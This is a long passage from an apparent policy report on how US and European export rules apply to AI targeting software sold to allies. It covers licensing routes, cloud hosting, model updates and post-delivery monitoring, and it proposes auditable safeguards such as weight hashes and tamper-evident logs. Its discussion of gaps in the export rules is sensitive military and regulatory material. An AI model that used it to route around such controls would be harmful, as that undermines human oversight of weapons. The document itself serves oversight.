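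The Federal Register published the full text a month later as the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Arms Sales Notification* (2026). Its technology annex describes IBCS as combining tracks from several sensors to provide "accurate target tracking and weapon firing solutions". According to the annex, nothing in the sale is classified above Secret, and an adversary could use knowledge of the software to develop countermeasures. The annex also includes a finding that Kuwait can protect the technology about as well as the United States does.

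Both notices describe a software-heavy system mostly by listing countable items. The Kuwait notice gives the number of relays requested, but not which version of the software Kuwait will get or how often Northrop Grumman may change it.

It is unclear how the United States authorised NATO's purchase of Maven. NATO's software agency bought the system from Palantir, so a licensed commercial sale, or a sale that needed no licence, is more likely than a Foreign Military Sale. NATO is in the group with the higher thresholds for notifying Congress, but it didn't disclose the price, so outsiders can't tell whether the purchase passed $100 million. Even if it did, Congress would have received a notice only if the State Department controlled the software.

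How much the public learns about a sale depends on the sales route and the product's classification, not on whether NATO is the buyer. When NATO's support agency sought parts and services for Stinger missiles through a Foreign Military Sale in December 2025, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency announced the estimated cost, $136.1 million, on the day it notified Congress. For software, both the route and the classification can keep such details from the public.

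### The exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia and the United Kingdom have a route that other NATO members and allies lack. Section 126.7 of the US arms regulations lets companies and governments in the three AUKUS countries exchange many munitions-list items without a licence. AUKUS is their joint defence partnership. The State Department introduced the exemption in 2024 and published the final rule on 30 December 2025. It has five conditions:

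- The transfer must be to or within the territory of the three countries.
- Each party must be an eligible US company or person registered with State, a national government department of one of the three countries, or an Authorised User.
- The Excluded Technology List must not rule out the item or service.
- The value must not exceed the notification thresholds, and the transfer must not involve making significant military equipment abroad.
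- The sender must follow the usual rules on marking and paperwork.

Authorised Users are British and Australian companies and other bodies that have signed compliance terms and passed their own government's vetting. More than 700 had enrolled by the time of the final rule. The British defence ministry doesn't have to enrol, because it qualifies as a national department. Parties to an exempt transfer don't sign a DSP-83.

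Some of the excluded items matter for intelligence software. The list excludes classified articles under Category XI(b), which covers software for analysing radio signals, along with classified technical data and services directly related to them. Another entry excludes classified data and services for certain other electronics, including intercept systems that provide immediate threat recognition or targeting. State's explanation of the list doesn't treat AI as a separate category.

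A company that commented on the rule described a case in which Australia's defence department hires an American company for advice on an XI(b) system. The adviser exports no hardware, software or American technical data, but has to read classified Australian documents. The commenter asked State to let the exemption cover this work. State refused to exempt classified services for classified XI(b) systems, even if no American technology is transferred, because it also wants some control over how Americans use their expertise. But a service doesn't become classified merely because the adviser handles classified information.

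If the buyer in the invented sale were the British army, the signals module could therefore probably be exported without a licence, as long as it were unclassified and no other exclusion applied. A version with a classified library of Russian radio signatures would need a licence. The same distinction would apply to the engineers' maintenance work.

The exemption also leaves American control in place after delivery. A British company that used exempt American technical data to make a new defence article would still need American permission to send that article to Poland. The same rule could apply to retrained weights if they count as a defence article.

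The final rule added a second exemption for supporting the three countries' armed forces in the field, including outside their own territory. It covers moving defence articles that State originally approved for export, but not defence services. An engineer who followed a British brigade to Estonia to retrain its model might therefore need separate approval.

State tells companies to compare the value of each shipment in an exempt transfer, not the value of the whole contract, with the notification thresholds. This is easy to do for physical goods, but a software programme worth $300 million could be delivered in dozens of small updates, each worth far less than $100 million. When one company asked whether the same method applied to transfers of technical data and services, State only referred it to the existing guidance on shipments.

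### The case for faster sales

An ally that waits two years for a command system has to defend itself without it in the meantime, and its staff can't practise with the Americans they would fight alongside. The executive order of April 2025 treats a fast sales system as essential to defence cooperation. It also aims to lower unit costs for the United States and its partners by designing products for export from the start, improving financing and making contracts more flexible. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's bipartisan *FMS TIGER Task Force Report* (2024) had already recommended adjusting the thresholds for inflation.

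The argument is stronger for software than for most hardware, because a recognition model that arrives a year late may have missed a year of changes in enemy vehicles and camouflage, while a late howitzer still fires as designed. An impatient ally can also buy from a French or Israeli company, which would leave Washington with no say over how the ally uses the software.

The AUKUS exemption suggests that governments can save time while still reviewing the most sensitive items. Over a three-month period, the State Department found that about 18 percent of licence requests for Australia and the United Kingdom involved items on the Excluded Technology List. It processed these requests in 16.6 days on average. Most software projects can accommodate a review of that length.

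Raising the notification thresholds would probably save much less time. Colby Goodman of Transparency International told Shetty that most of the delays occur within the executive branch. The waiting period for a NATO member is only 15 days, although the informal review before it can take longer. Some increase is reasonable, since the $25 million threshold would be roughly $45 million if adjusted for inflation since 2002, but the House bill's $105 million is more than twice that. Under the bill, Congress would no longer be notified of many sales, and the process would be only slightly faster.

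Some legislators want to extend the favoured terms to more buyers instead. In May 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill to give Taiwan the 15-day review and higher thresholds, according to Breaking Defense's *House Foreign Affairs greenlights trio of arms sale bills including Taiwan support* (2026).

Better information may help more than either change. The White House's *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026), Executive Order 14383, requires the departments to start publishing quarterly figures on government sales and export licences. If those figures separate the time each agency takes, they could show where sales are delayed.

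### Tests of the buyer

Officials must still assess the buyer when they decide quickly. American arms transfer policy comes from a 2018 presidential memorandum, which Order 14268 reinstated. Under the memorandum, officials weigh American security and economic interests, relations with the buyer, the risk that the technology will spread, and human rights. They must refuse a transfer if they have actual knowledge that the buyer will use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. They will rarely have such knowledge about an ally's future strikes.

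Order 14268 also required the State Department to draw up a list of priority partners. Order 14383 favours buyers that have invested in their own defence, are important to American military plans or contribute to American economic security. It also called for a catalogue, due in June 2026, of weapons that the government should encourage allies to buy.

The Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* argues that the 2026 order puts commercial aims ahead of strategic ones. The order's text largely supports this reading, since it focuses on factories, supply chains and foreign capital. But the order supplements the 2018 policy rather than replacing it, so that policy's human rights factors still apply. The new priorities would favour a NATO member with a large defence budget regardless of how carefully its officers check targets.

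The Leahy laws are stricter but seldom apply to this kind of sale. They bar American assistance to a unit of a foreign force if there is credible information that the unit has committed gross violations of human rights, such as torture or extrajudicial killing. The government applies them to aid, not to purchases a country makes with its own money, as Kuwait is doing with IBCS. If the United States paid for an ally's targeting software, officials would have to vet the unit receiving it, but they would examine the unit's past conduct, not how it planned to use the software.

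European governments assess their own exporters' sales. EU members share eight criteria, agreed in 2008, and the United Kingdom has a similar set, last revised in 2021. The criteria include the buyer's human rights record, regional stability, the security of allies and the risk that goods will end up with someone else. Officials must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the items for internal repression or serious violations of the law of war. This threshold for refusal is lower than the American standard of actual knowledge. Each government applies the criteria itself, so two governments can disagree about the same buyer.

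The Arms Trade Treaty sets two further tests for states that have joined it. Article 6 forbids a transfer if the exporting government knows that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or specified war crimes, or if the transfer would break a UN arms embargo. If Article 6 doesn't forbid the sale, Article 7 requires the government to assess whether the arms could contribute to serious violations of human rights or the law of war, terrorism or organised crime. The government must also consider measures to reduce the risk, and refuse the sale if an "overriding" risk remains. The treaty probably doesn't cover stand-alone targeting software, so the EU and British criteria matter more for those sales.

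### Questions about the AI system itself

These tests all focus on the buyer's record and intentions. None expressly requires an official to find out how accurate the system is, who will approve its proposals or what data the buyer will add, even though these facts can determine whether a well-meaning army hits the wrong vehicle.

Accuracy is the easiest to quantify. Suppose the recognition model marks 200 objects a day as rocket launchers. If 95 percent of its marks are correct, as in tests over dry, open ground, ten a day are false. Over the buyer's snowy forests, accuracy might fall to 80 percent, making 40 a day false. A licensing officer who knew only that the buyer was a reliable ally would have no reason to expect this drop.

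The buyer's procedure for approving targets could matter as much as its human rights record. Of two armies with excellent records, one may require two analysts to check each target the software marks against a second source, while the other lets a single officer approve it in 20 seconds. European officials can ask about the procedure when they assess the risk of violations. Members of the Arms Trade Treaty have another reason to ask, because Article 7 requires them to consider measures that could reduce the risk. But officials can complete the assessment without asking.

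The data the buyer will add is harder to assess, because the buyer may not yet know what it will be. The NATO army might first load drone pictures of vehicles and later connect phone records or a list of suspected fighters. A program that officials approved for finding launchers would then help pick out people. The end-use promise might be broad enough to allow this, and nothing in the tests of the buyer would require officials to review the sale again.

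These gaps exist for sensible reasons. Questions about the buyer are often enough for a physical weapon, because the maker has tested it and the buyer can't retrain it. Officials also trust allied armies to have their own lawyers and procedures. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires most NATO members to review the legality of new weapons and methods of warfare, although governments disagree about whether this duty covers decision-support software.

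Asking about these matters needn't delay a sale by much. The company should already have test results, and a competent army will have written down who may approve a target. An exporting government could request both with the licence application, along with a short description of the data the buyer expects to connect in its first year. For sales to close allies, it could accept the buyer's own legal review instead of repeating it. Even if a $90 million sale to a NATO member needed no notice to Congress, the government would then have a record of what the system could do, and under whose control, when it approved the sale.

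## Delivering the software through cloud access, updates and engineers

The American company in the invented sale can now deliver the $90 million package. It could give the army a disk, let the army's staff log in to servers in Virginia, or rent space in a data centre in the capital of the army's country. Under US law, the choice affects when an export takes place and sometimes whether one takes place.

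### When an export takes place

Under the State Department's *22 CFR Part 120*, which defines terms for the US arms regulations, a company exports a defence article when it sends or takes it out of the country "in any manner". This covers downloads as well as physical shipments.

A company also exports technical data by releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. If a French programmer in the Virginia office opens the signals module's source code, the company has exported it to France, to any other country where the programmer has ever been a citizen, and to any country where the programmer is now a permanent resident. Under Commerce's rules for dual-use items, such a release counts as an export only to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

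Release can happen through inspection, conversation or writing. It also happens when someone uses a password or decryption key to open technical data for a foreign person, or to decrypt it outside the United States. The company needs approval before giving a foreign person a password that could open such data.

Showing someone the software isn't always a release. Visiting officers who see four launchers marked on a map learn little about how the program works. If a developer then opens the settings and explains why the model misses vehicles under camouflage nets, the company has probably released technical data. Friling Law warns that a video call about system design, or access to a code repository, can also count as a release.

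### Encrypted files

The State Department created an exclusion for encrypted data in a rule that the Federal Register (2019) published in December 2019. The conditions appear in the eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*:

- The technical data is unclassified.
- It stays encrypted all the way from the sender, or the sender's security boundary, to the recipient or the recipient's boundary.
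- The encryption meets a federal standard or is at least as strong as the common AES-128 method.
- No third party has the means to decrypt it.
- Nobody sends it from a country on State's proscribed list, or deliberately sends it to one or stores it there.

The company could therefore keep a backup of an unclassified recognition model in Frankfurt without a licence, but it would lose the exclusion if the data centre's operator held the decryption keys.

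Encryption helps much less once the software runs, because a server ordinarily has to decrypt a model's weights to use them. When the Frankfurt server decrypts them to search a drone picture, someone has used a key to make technical data readable outside the United States, which is a release. An engineer who flies to the army's capital with an encrypted laptop does not export anything by arriving, but needs authorization to decrypt the file there.

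It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers the signals module, because the exclusion applies to "technical data" and Category XI(b) currently lists intelligence software separately. The company would be wise to ask State before relying on encryption for that module.

### Software that the buyer never downloads

Commerce is fairly permissive about software that customers use remotely. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the department's export bureau, BIS, considered an online store whose customers ran programs on the provider's servers without downloading them. BIS found no export of software, because the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. It reached the same conclusion for foreign government users of certain encryption software on American servers, but warned that technology might still be exported.

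The position assumes that users can't download the software and don't receive any code, licence key or controlled technology, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) adds that BIS's opinions address particular facts and mainly concern cloud providers, not their customers. The June 2026 letter on Anthropic's models is hard to reconcile with those opinions, since foreign users never downloaded the models.

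Congress may change the law through the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would let Commerce require licences for remote use of any item under its rules if the Secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and it was still in a Senate committee in March. The act alone wouldn't restrict an allied army, because Commerce would first have to write regulations naming the items and users. In November Commerce issued its rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies, which Wiley Rein says narrows the older position without overturning it.

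The State Department's regulations contain no matching exception. They list seven activities that are not exports, and remote use of a program isn't among them. If the company ran the signals module in Virginia on the army's radio intercepts, the code would stay in the United States, but the company would still seem to be helping a foreign army operate or use a defence article. That help is a defence service, and performing a defence service for a foreign person counts as an export wherever it happens. The company could argue that it only rents out a tool, but that argument is weak if its staff also maintain the module and tune it for the army.

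Hosting therefore does little to help the company in this sale. It can avoid exporting the platform and the language model as software, but those parts probably needed no licence anyway. The signals module would still need the State Department's approval.

European law defines exports more broadly. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, an export includes making software or technology available in electronic form to people outside the EU, and describing technology over the telephone. The United Kingdom's Export Control Order 2008 covers electronic transfers. A French company that lets the Canadian army download a listed program has clearly exported it. Neither text settles whether the company has exported the program if it runs in Paris and the Canadians only send pictures to it. "Available" could mean available to copy or available to use, so a careful company would ask its licensing authority.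 Neither law has a written exclusion for encrypted storage like the American one, so exporters depend on national guidance. For military software, each EU government's own law also matters.

### Three places to run the model

The place where the recognition model runs determines who has practical control of it.

| | Army's isolated network | Seller's servers | Commercial cloud in the army's country |
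|---|---|---|---|
| Who can copy the weights | Army administrators | Seller | Whoever holds the administrator rights and keys |
| Who sees the logs | Army, and the seller if the army shares them | Seller, and the army if the contract provides for it | Account holder; the operator sees some records of use |
| Who pushes updates | Army staff install what the seller supplies | Seller, at any time | Seller, if the army gives it access |
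| Who can switch it off | Army; the seller can only withhold support | Seller | Account holder or cloud operator |

On an isolated network, an engineer might bring each update on an encrypted drive, and army technicians would check it before installing it. The seller learns about errors only when the army reports them. This arrangement suits field operations because US rules let an army take a defence article on a deployment or exercise abroad without new approval, as long as the army keeps possession of it and its use and user stay the same.

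A seller that hosts the model can replace its weights overnight without changing the interface officers use. The seller could also see from the logs which roads the army is watching, and many armies would therefore refuse to use a seller-hosted model for secret work.

In a commercial cloud, who controls the accounts matters more than where the servers are. If the army holds the keys and administrator rights, the company may have no more access than it would to an isolated network, though the cloud operator could still shut the machines down. If the company keeps the keys, this is much like hosting by the seller, except that the weights are now abroad and the company has exported them. A licensing officer should therefore ask for a list of administrators as well as the location of the servers.

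### A year of updates

Suppose the recognition model is on the munitions list because its Pentagon contract did not mention civil uses and the company is still improving its basic performance. The State Department has approved an agreement for the army's intelligence staff to use a model that finds twelve types of vehicle in drone video. The army runs it on an isolated network.

Under the State Department's *22 CFR Part 124*, which governs these agreements, the approval covers the items, uses and parties that the company described in its application, including any letters of explanation sent with it. A new version of the software exceeds the approval when it no longer fits that description, whatever its version number.

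In February the company fixes a fault that made the program crash. Maintenance for a NATO country doesn't need an agreement if it improves only reliability or ease of maintenance. To qualify for this exemption, the article must be unclassified, of American origin and in the army's inventory, and the company can't pass on source code or details of the software's design. The exemption excludes the imaging systems in Category XII(c), so the category assigned before the sale can determine whether the company needs an agreement to fix a crash.

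In April the engineers retrain the model for snow, using 6,000 local pictures. Of the 200 rocket-launcher marks it makes each day over the army's forests, the number that are false falls from 40 to 16. The regulations list accuracy and reliability as separate measures of performance, and their example of better reliability is a longer time between failures. The retraining therefore probably falls outside the maintenance exemption, although the company might call it better reliability, and the company needs an agreement that already covers it.

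In July the company adds a thirteenth type of vehicle, a mobile radar. The model now does something that State did not approve, so the parties must submit an amendment, which can't take effect until State approves it.

In September the army's own data staff train the model to mark armed people on foot. The company has sent nothing and may not know about the training. The new use may still need the State Department's approval, because changing a defence article's end-use within the same country counts as a retransfer. Marking people is a change if the approved end-use is "vehicle recognition", but probably not if it is "support to intelligence and targeting".

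### Who controls the retrained weights

The contract can give the army ownership of the new weights, but they remain subject to American control. Every technical assistance agreement must contain a clause restricting transfers of the exported technical data and services, and of any defence article produced from them. The army needs the State Department's permission to transfer such an article to another foreign person, unless the agreement or one of two named exemptions allows it. The clauses on the US government's role also remain binding after the agreement ends.

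Because the clause covers services as well as data, it can apply to more than the code. If the army discards the American weights and trains a new network on its own pictures with the engineers' help, it may still need American consent to share that network, provided the network is a defence article.

Commerce's rules, by contrast, cover a foreign-made item only in certain cases, such as when it contains enough American content. The American share of a machine can be calculated from the prices of its parts, but there is no obvious way to calculate it for retrained weights, since training can change every number in the file.

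In November the army sends its improved weights back to the company. If the weights are on the country's military list, the army probably needs its government's permission, although some governments may let the defence ministry approve its own transfers. If an EU army's weights were only on the dual-use list, a standing EU authorisation for exports to the United States and other close partners would probably cover them. The weights may also be classified if the training pictures were. SIPRI notes that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters. An army's data staff could easily make the same mistake when they send a file back to the supplier.

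The State Department treats a defence article that enters the United States and will go back abroad as a temporary import, which needs approval or an exemption. This makes sense for a howitzer sent for repair, but it fits model weights less well, because the army keeps a copy of what it sends. If the company improves the model again and sends it back, that is a new export. An exclusion for returning foreign articles doesn't apply if someone has changed their basic performance or built an American defence article into them.

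None of these rules stops the company from using what it learned from the army's pictures to improve its product for American customers. The army would have to forbid that in the contract or as a condition of its own export permission.

### The engineers' agreement

A technical assistance agreement is a contract that State must approve before a company provides defence services. The company needs one for the six engineers' work on the signals module and, in this example, on the recognition model. The requirement applies even if the engineers use only public information, so a lesson on open-source training tools needs approval if it is meant to improve a listed model. The company doesn't need an agreement to train soldiers in basic operation and maintenance of an article they lawfully received.

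The agreement must describe the assistance, set its duration and name the countries involved. It must identify the exported articles as precisely as possible, for example by military name, stock number or nameplate data. Software has no nameplate, so the company would have to use a version number or a file's digital fingerprint, both of which change with every release. Because the engineers' work alone costs $15 million, above the $500,000 threshold, the company must also make a statement about political contributions, fees and commissions.

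The engineers' daily decisions can change the system more than a new file does. The recognition model gives each object a score between 0 and 1, and marks those above 0.9. Officers complain that it misses launchers, so an engineer lowers the threshold to 0.7. The model then marks 300 objects a day instead of 200. The army finds 41 more real launchers each day, but false marks rise from 16 to 75. No code or weights have crossed the border, and an official comparing version numbers would see no change. In Friling Law's view, optimising or troubleshooting a targeting system for foreigners can still be a defence service.

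The engineers also teach the army's staff, who after a year may know how to choose training pictures and recognise a badly trained model. The staff will keep that knowledge when the code is out of date. That knowledge matters most for the recognition model, because the basic methods are widely known but skill in applying them is scarcer. For the signals module, the code may still matter more than what the staff learn, since it can contain years of work on identifying foreign radios.

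### Licences for a product that changes every week

NATO's Maven gained more than 50 applications during 2025, about one a week. An approval that describes such a system as it was on the day of signing would soon be out of date.

The State Department could tie each approval to a specific version of the software. Officials would then know what they had approved and could ask for test results. But even if the department decided every request in 16.6 days, its average for reviewing excluded technology under the AUKUS exemption, an army whose software was updated weekly would always be at least two releases behind. It would wait just as long for a correction to a model that was marking the wrong vehicles.

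A broad licence for "the recognition model and all updates" avoids the delay, but it could allow the July and September changes without anyone at State considering them. It also fits poorly with the requirement for precise descriptions.

A better licence for the recognition model would describe functions instead of versions. It could allow any update that keeps to the twelve vehicle types, uses drone video and has no direct connection to a weapon. The company would ask before going outside those limits. It would also run each release on the same test pictures and report the results and threshold settings every quarter. The February and April updates could go ahead at once, but adding radar data or recognition of armed people would need a decision.

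Commerce's November rule on advanced chips offers a partial precedent. Morrison Foerster says the rule can apply when a data centre changes its use after the original export, even if the current holder had no part in that export. State may not need a new regulation to try something similar with software, because its existing rules allow special authorisations for pilot programmes.

A licence based on functions has the weakness that the company judges its own updates. Retraining can also make a model worse at something the test pictures don't include, so officials would need to renew the test set as the army's surroundings and targets change. Approving each major version is still worth the delay for a signals module with a classified library, because releases are rarer and a mistake could expose more.

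## Setting conditions of use and checking them after delivery

By the end of the first year, the NATO army in the hypothetical sale is running a recognition model quite different from the one the State Department approved. American officials can object to a new use only if the terms of sale exclude it and someone discovers it. The United States has two programmes for checking arms after delivery, but their inspectors mostly count and examine physical objects.

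### Blue Lantern and Golden Sentry

Section 40A of the Arms Export Control Act requires the government to monitor the arms it sells or licenses for export. According to DSCA's handbook, the monitoring must give "reasonable assurance", as far as practicable, that buyers are meeting American requirements on use, transfer and security.

The State Department checks commercial sales through its Blue Lantern program, and the Pentagon checks government-to-government sales through Golden Sentry. In the invented sale, Blue Lantern could cover the signals module and any other part on the munitions list. It wouldn't cover the basic platform or the commercial language model if they need no State licence. If the army bought the whole package from the US government, Golden Sentry should cover all of it.

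Blue Lantern checks can take place before State issues a licence, before shipment or after delivery. Officials confirm that the foreign parties exist and that the deal is genuine. After delivery, they can also check whether the goods arrived and whether the buyer stores them securely.

| Fiscal year | Checks begun | Checks closed | Unfavourable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 305 | 226 | 30% |
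| 2024 | 292 | 341 | More than a third |
| 2025 | More than 390 | More than 350 | 27% |

The 2022 figures come from the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, and the later ones from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In 2025 the most common cause of an unfavourable result was refusal to cooperate, which accounted for 55 cases, up from 32 the year before. In 20 cases officials couldn't confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in five the storage wasn't secure. The law firm's list of leading causes has no category for forbidden use of the goods, although some of the 29 cases of "derogatory information" or unreliable parties might involve it.

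State uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to flag applications for possible checks, so doubtful deals are probably over-represented and the 27 percent should not be read as the share of all exports that go wrong. The programme is also small for the trade it covers. The Congressional Research Service (2026) puts State's total for the year at $226.8 billion.

*U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes Golden Sentry's two levels of checking. For routine monitoring, American military staff at an embassy must look at an American-supplied item at least once a quarter, in the course of other duties. In one country, an official noticed markings on some vehicles that suggested the buyer had moved them to a unit the United States had not authorised.

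Enhanced monitoring is for more sensitive items. Every year officials inspect the buyer's storage sites and check the inventory by serial number. One official told GAO that he always looked at the seals on missile containers and examined the missile for tampering if a seal was broken.

In 2023 the enhanced list had 19 entries, according to the Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024). Most were missiles, and the others included night-vision devices, large drones and equipment for secure communications. None was stand-alone software for choosing targets. The current list is on a restricted Pentagon website.

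### Checks by European governments

European governments do most of their checking before they grant a licence. In 2015 Germany adopted on-site checks after delivery, mainly for small arms and light weapons, and Switzerland has made similar checks since the early 2010s. The German checks are for state buyers outside the EU, NATO and a few countries that Germany treats like NATO members, so they wouldn't apply to the army in the invented sale. The United Kingdom has traditionally relied on its assessment before export and on reports from its embassies. If the army bought its package from a European company, foreign officials probably wouldn't visit to check how it was using the software.

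### Finding a weapon and finding out how it was used

GAO's *Yemen* (2022) examined American support for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had been fighting in Yemen since 2015. It drew on sales and training data, monitoring reports, assessments of proposed sales, and interviews with officials in Washington, at the US military command for the region and in both countries. The support came to at least $54.6 billion over seven fiscal years, most of it equipment and services the two countries bought through Foreign Military Sales.

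American officials had investigated claims that the buyers passed equipment to others, including, in 2020, armoured vehicles that the Emirates had allegedly given to partners in Yemen. But the Pentagon had not reported to the State Department any possible unauthorised use by either country, and the department couldn't show that it had investigated any. Meanwhile UN investigators had published detailed accounts of dozens of coalition airstrikes that killed or injured civilians.

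Officials gave several reasons. Neither the State Department nor the Pentagon had defined "misuse", and both said that harming civilians would not necessarily count. The Pentagon had no way to track how buyers used what they bought, and its officials said that information was hard to get from sovereign countries. State disputed GAO's overall conclusion and supplied documents on its oversight, but GAO said these didn't change its finding, as WTOP (2022) reported.

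In Ukraine the main difficulty was finding the weapons. The inspector general's 2024 evaluation found that in June 2023 inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in items under enhanced monitoring, or 59 percent. In a statistical sample of 303 items, American staff had checked 15 inside Ukraine and 47 in a neighbouring country, Ukrainian forces had checked 73, and 192 were overdue. The Pentagon had few inspectors, restricted their movement inside Ukraine, and had no procedure for monitoring in a war zone until December 2022.

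A weapon can be overdue for inventory without being lost. The evaluators did not try to determine whether anyone had diverted weapons, and Defense One (2024) reported that the inspector general hadn't found systematic diversion of key weapons. According to DoD OIG's *Follow-Up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024), compliance with the inventory rules rose from 40 to 88 percent in under a year, while the number of items grew by 81 percent. The inspector general partly credited quarterly reports from the Ukrainians themselves. But GAO's *Ukraine* (2024) found that the Pentagon had not formally assessed whether its modified approach, including this self-reporting, was effective. GAO's recommendation that it do so was still open in 2025.

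DoD OIG's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) assessed how well the programme was working. Defense News (2025) reports that in November 2024 the Pentagon had records for 44 percent of the items under enhanced monitoring in Israel, down from 69 percent before the war in Gaza. Investigators blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions.

The Ukrainian and Israeli figures measure whether officials can account for an item, not what the buyer aimed it at. Tracking location is a sensible priority for a portable missile that a terrorist could fire at an airliner. But targeting software can stay in the approved building, on the approved computers, and still be used to pick out people whom the seller never agreed to help target.

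GAO said in 2025 that Golden Sentry was "not designed to identify purpose violations". As of February that year, DSCA's tracker listed 158 possible violations of all kinds. Of the 53 cases still open, 23 had been with State for more than three years. State had reported three violations to Congress since 2019 and couldn't document whether most of the others had met the legal test for reporting.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

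After the Yemen audit, State created a procedure for responding to reports of civilian harm. From August 2023, its staff could analyse a reported incident, determine whether the buyer had used an American weapon, and plan a response. GAO's *Human Rights* (2025) found that State had received 617 reports by December 2024 and had not completed an investigation of any that it considered credible. State also did not accept reports directly from outside the US government, although the UN and others had identified thousands of incidents in the war between Israel and Hamas alone.

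In December 2025 State told GAO that it no longer used the procedure. It said no statute required the work and the government wouldn't fund it well enough. A month later State added that it still tracked incidents of civilian harm for its reviews of arms sales. The Pentagon finished a study of Golden Sentry's scope in 2025, and officials said it might lead to changes. But GAO still listed three of its four Yemen recommendations as open in spring 2026.

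The Pentagon has also been cutting back its own work on civilian harm. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the inspector general found officials had effectively been shutting down parts of a programme that Congress requires. The programme mainly concerns American operations, but the Pentagon had cited related guidance when GAO asked how it would handle reports about allies.

Executive Order 14383, which the White House issued in February 2026, is mainly about using arms sales to expand American production, but one part deals with monitoring. It told the Pentagon to write clear criteria for enhanced monitoring, and told State, the Pentagon and Commerce to set up a group to coordinate their checks. The criteria appeared on 13 May in DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026). Officials must consider three dangers:

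- Disclosure of an item's critical technology could cost the United States a military or intelligence advantage.
- An unauthorised transfer of built-in encryption could compromise American communications.
- An item that is easy to carry and hide could reach terrorists or saboteurs.

A recognition model could qualify under the first of these, since an enemy who studied its weights might learn how to hide vehicles from it. But all three concern unauthorized people obtaining the item, so none would cover an allied army that kept the model secure but used it carelessly.

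The same memo allows more suitable checks. It permits enhanced monitoring for a single sale, along with extra measures such as electronic monitoring or frequent testing, at the buyer's expense. If the invented package were a government sale, the Pentagon could probably, without a new regulation, require the army to keep logs and test each new version.

### Conditions that an inspector can check

Inspectors need specific terms to check against. In one case GAO reviewed, officials suspected that a buyer was using an American aircraft for unauthorised purposes. State decided there was no violation because the sale agreement had not clearly limited how the buyer could use the aircraft. State then told the embassy to clarify the requirements.

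The phrase "support to intelligence and targeting" would cause the same trouble in a software sale because it permits almost anything. Better terms for the recognition model would name the twelve vehicle types, the units allowed to use it and the kind of video it may search. They could also forbid the army to mark people and require an officer to check each target against a second source before approving it. State could attach these terms to its approval, or the Pentagon could write them into a Letter of Offer and Acceptance. If the model needed no licence, the company could still put them in its contract, but only the company could then enforce them.

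| Condition | Evidence | What the evidence could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The army runs only registered versions | Fingerprints of the weights and settings | Copies on other machines |
| Only the named units use the model | User list and login records | Shared passwords |
| No marking of people, and a second source for every target | Log of nominations and approvals | Work done outside the system |
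| Accuracy stays above an agreed level | Test results after each retraining | Conditions absent from the test pictures |

A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one of a model's weights produces a different code. An inspector can calculate the code for the model in use and check it against a register of permitted versions, much like checking a missile's serial number against a list. The register has to include the settings file, because lowering the detection threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 changes what officers see without changing the weights. When the army retrains the model, it registers the new version.

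Matching a model's fingerprint proves much less than matching a missile's serial number. A missile in the depot can't also be somewhere else, but there could be other copies of the model.

The user list should show each account's unit, rights, and opening and closing dates. An account at the interior ministry would be equivalent to those markings on the vehicles. The list should also name administrators, who may be able to copy the weights or switch off the log.

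The log is the best evidence of how the army uses the model. Suppose entry 4,812 records that version 7 marked a rocket launcher at 14:03 with a score of 0.93, and that a captain approved it at 14:05 after checking a radio intercept. To reveal tampering, the software stores each entry's fingerprint in the next entry. If someone later changes entry 4,812, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 4,813.

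An administrator with full control of the log could change an entry and hide the change by recalculating every later entry. The army can guard against this by sending the newest fingerprint each day to an outside body, such as the American embassy. The embassy would learn nothing about the targets, but comparing its fingerprints with the log would expose any change to earlier entries.

The log may still be incomplete. Officers might read a location off the screen and telephone it to the artillery without recording an approval. An auditor can look for such cases by comparing the log with the artillery's records. A strike without a matching log entry may have been based on other intelligence, so each mismatch needs an explanation before anyone treats it as a breach.

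Tests after retraining would show whether the model still works as well as it did when officials approved it. The army should run each version on the same set of pictures, which the model's trainers have never seen, because a model trained on the test pictures could score well on them and still fail in the field. It should report misses as well as false marks, since a model that marks almost nothing will make few false marks.

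Finally, the inspectors need a right to see the evidence. Buyers in government sales must already allow American officials to verify security and end use, according to the Defense Security Cooperation University's *End-Use Monitoring and Third-Party Transfers*. A standard clause in a 2007 memo from the Defense Security Cooperation Agency gives American officials access to the buyer's "inventory and accountability records". An army could reasonably argue that this wording does not cover a log of its targets. A software agreement should therefore name the logs, say how long the army must keep them and set a deadline for handing them over. The 2007 clause also lets the parties agree on "other means" of verification instead of inspections, which could include a remote check of fingerprints.

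### How many log entries to read

If the recognition model marks 200 objects a day, the log gains 73,000 entries a year. Nobody could check them all carefully, but checking a random sample can reveal a lot.

Suppose that 1 percent of the entries, or 730 a year, break the terms. If an auditor reads 50 entries chosen at random, the chance that all of them comply is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 0.61. The auditor therefore has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one breach. Reading 300 entries raises that chance to about 95 percent.

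A sample of 300 is practical, since checking it would take 50 hours at ten minutes an entry. The inspector general's sample in Ukraine was almost the same size, though that work involved comparing inventory records, which is easier than judging an officer's decision.

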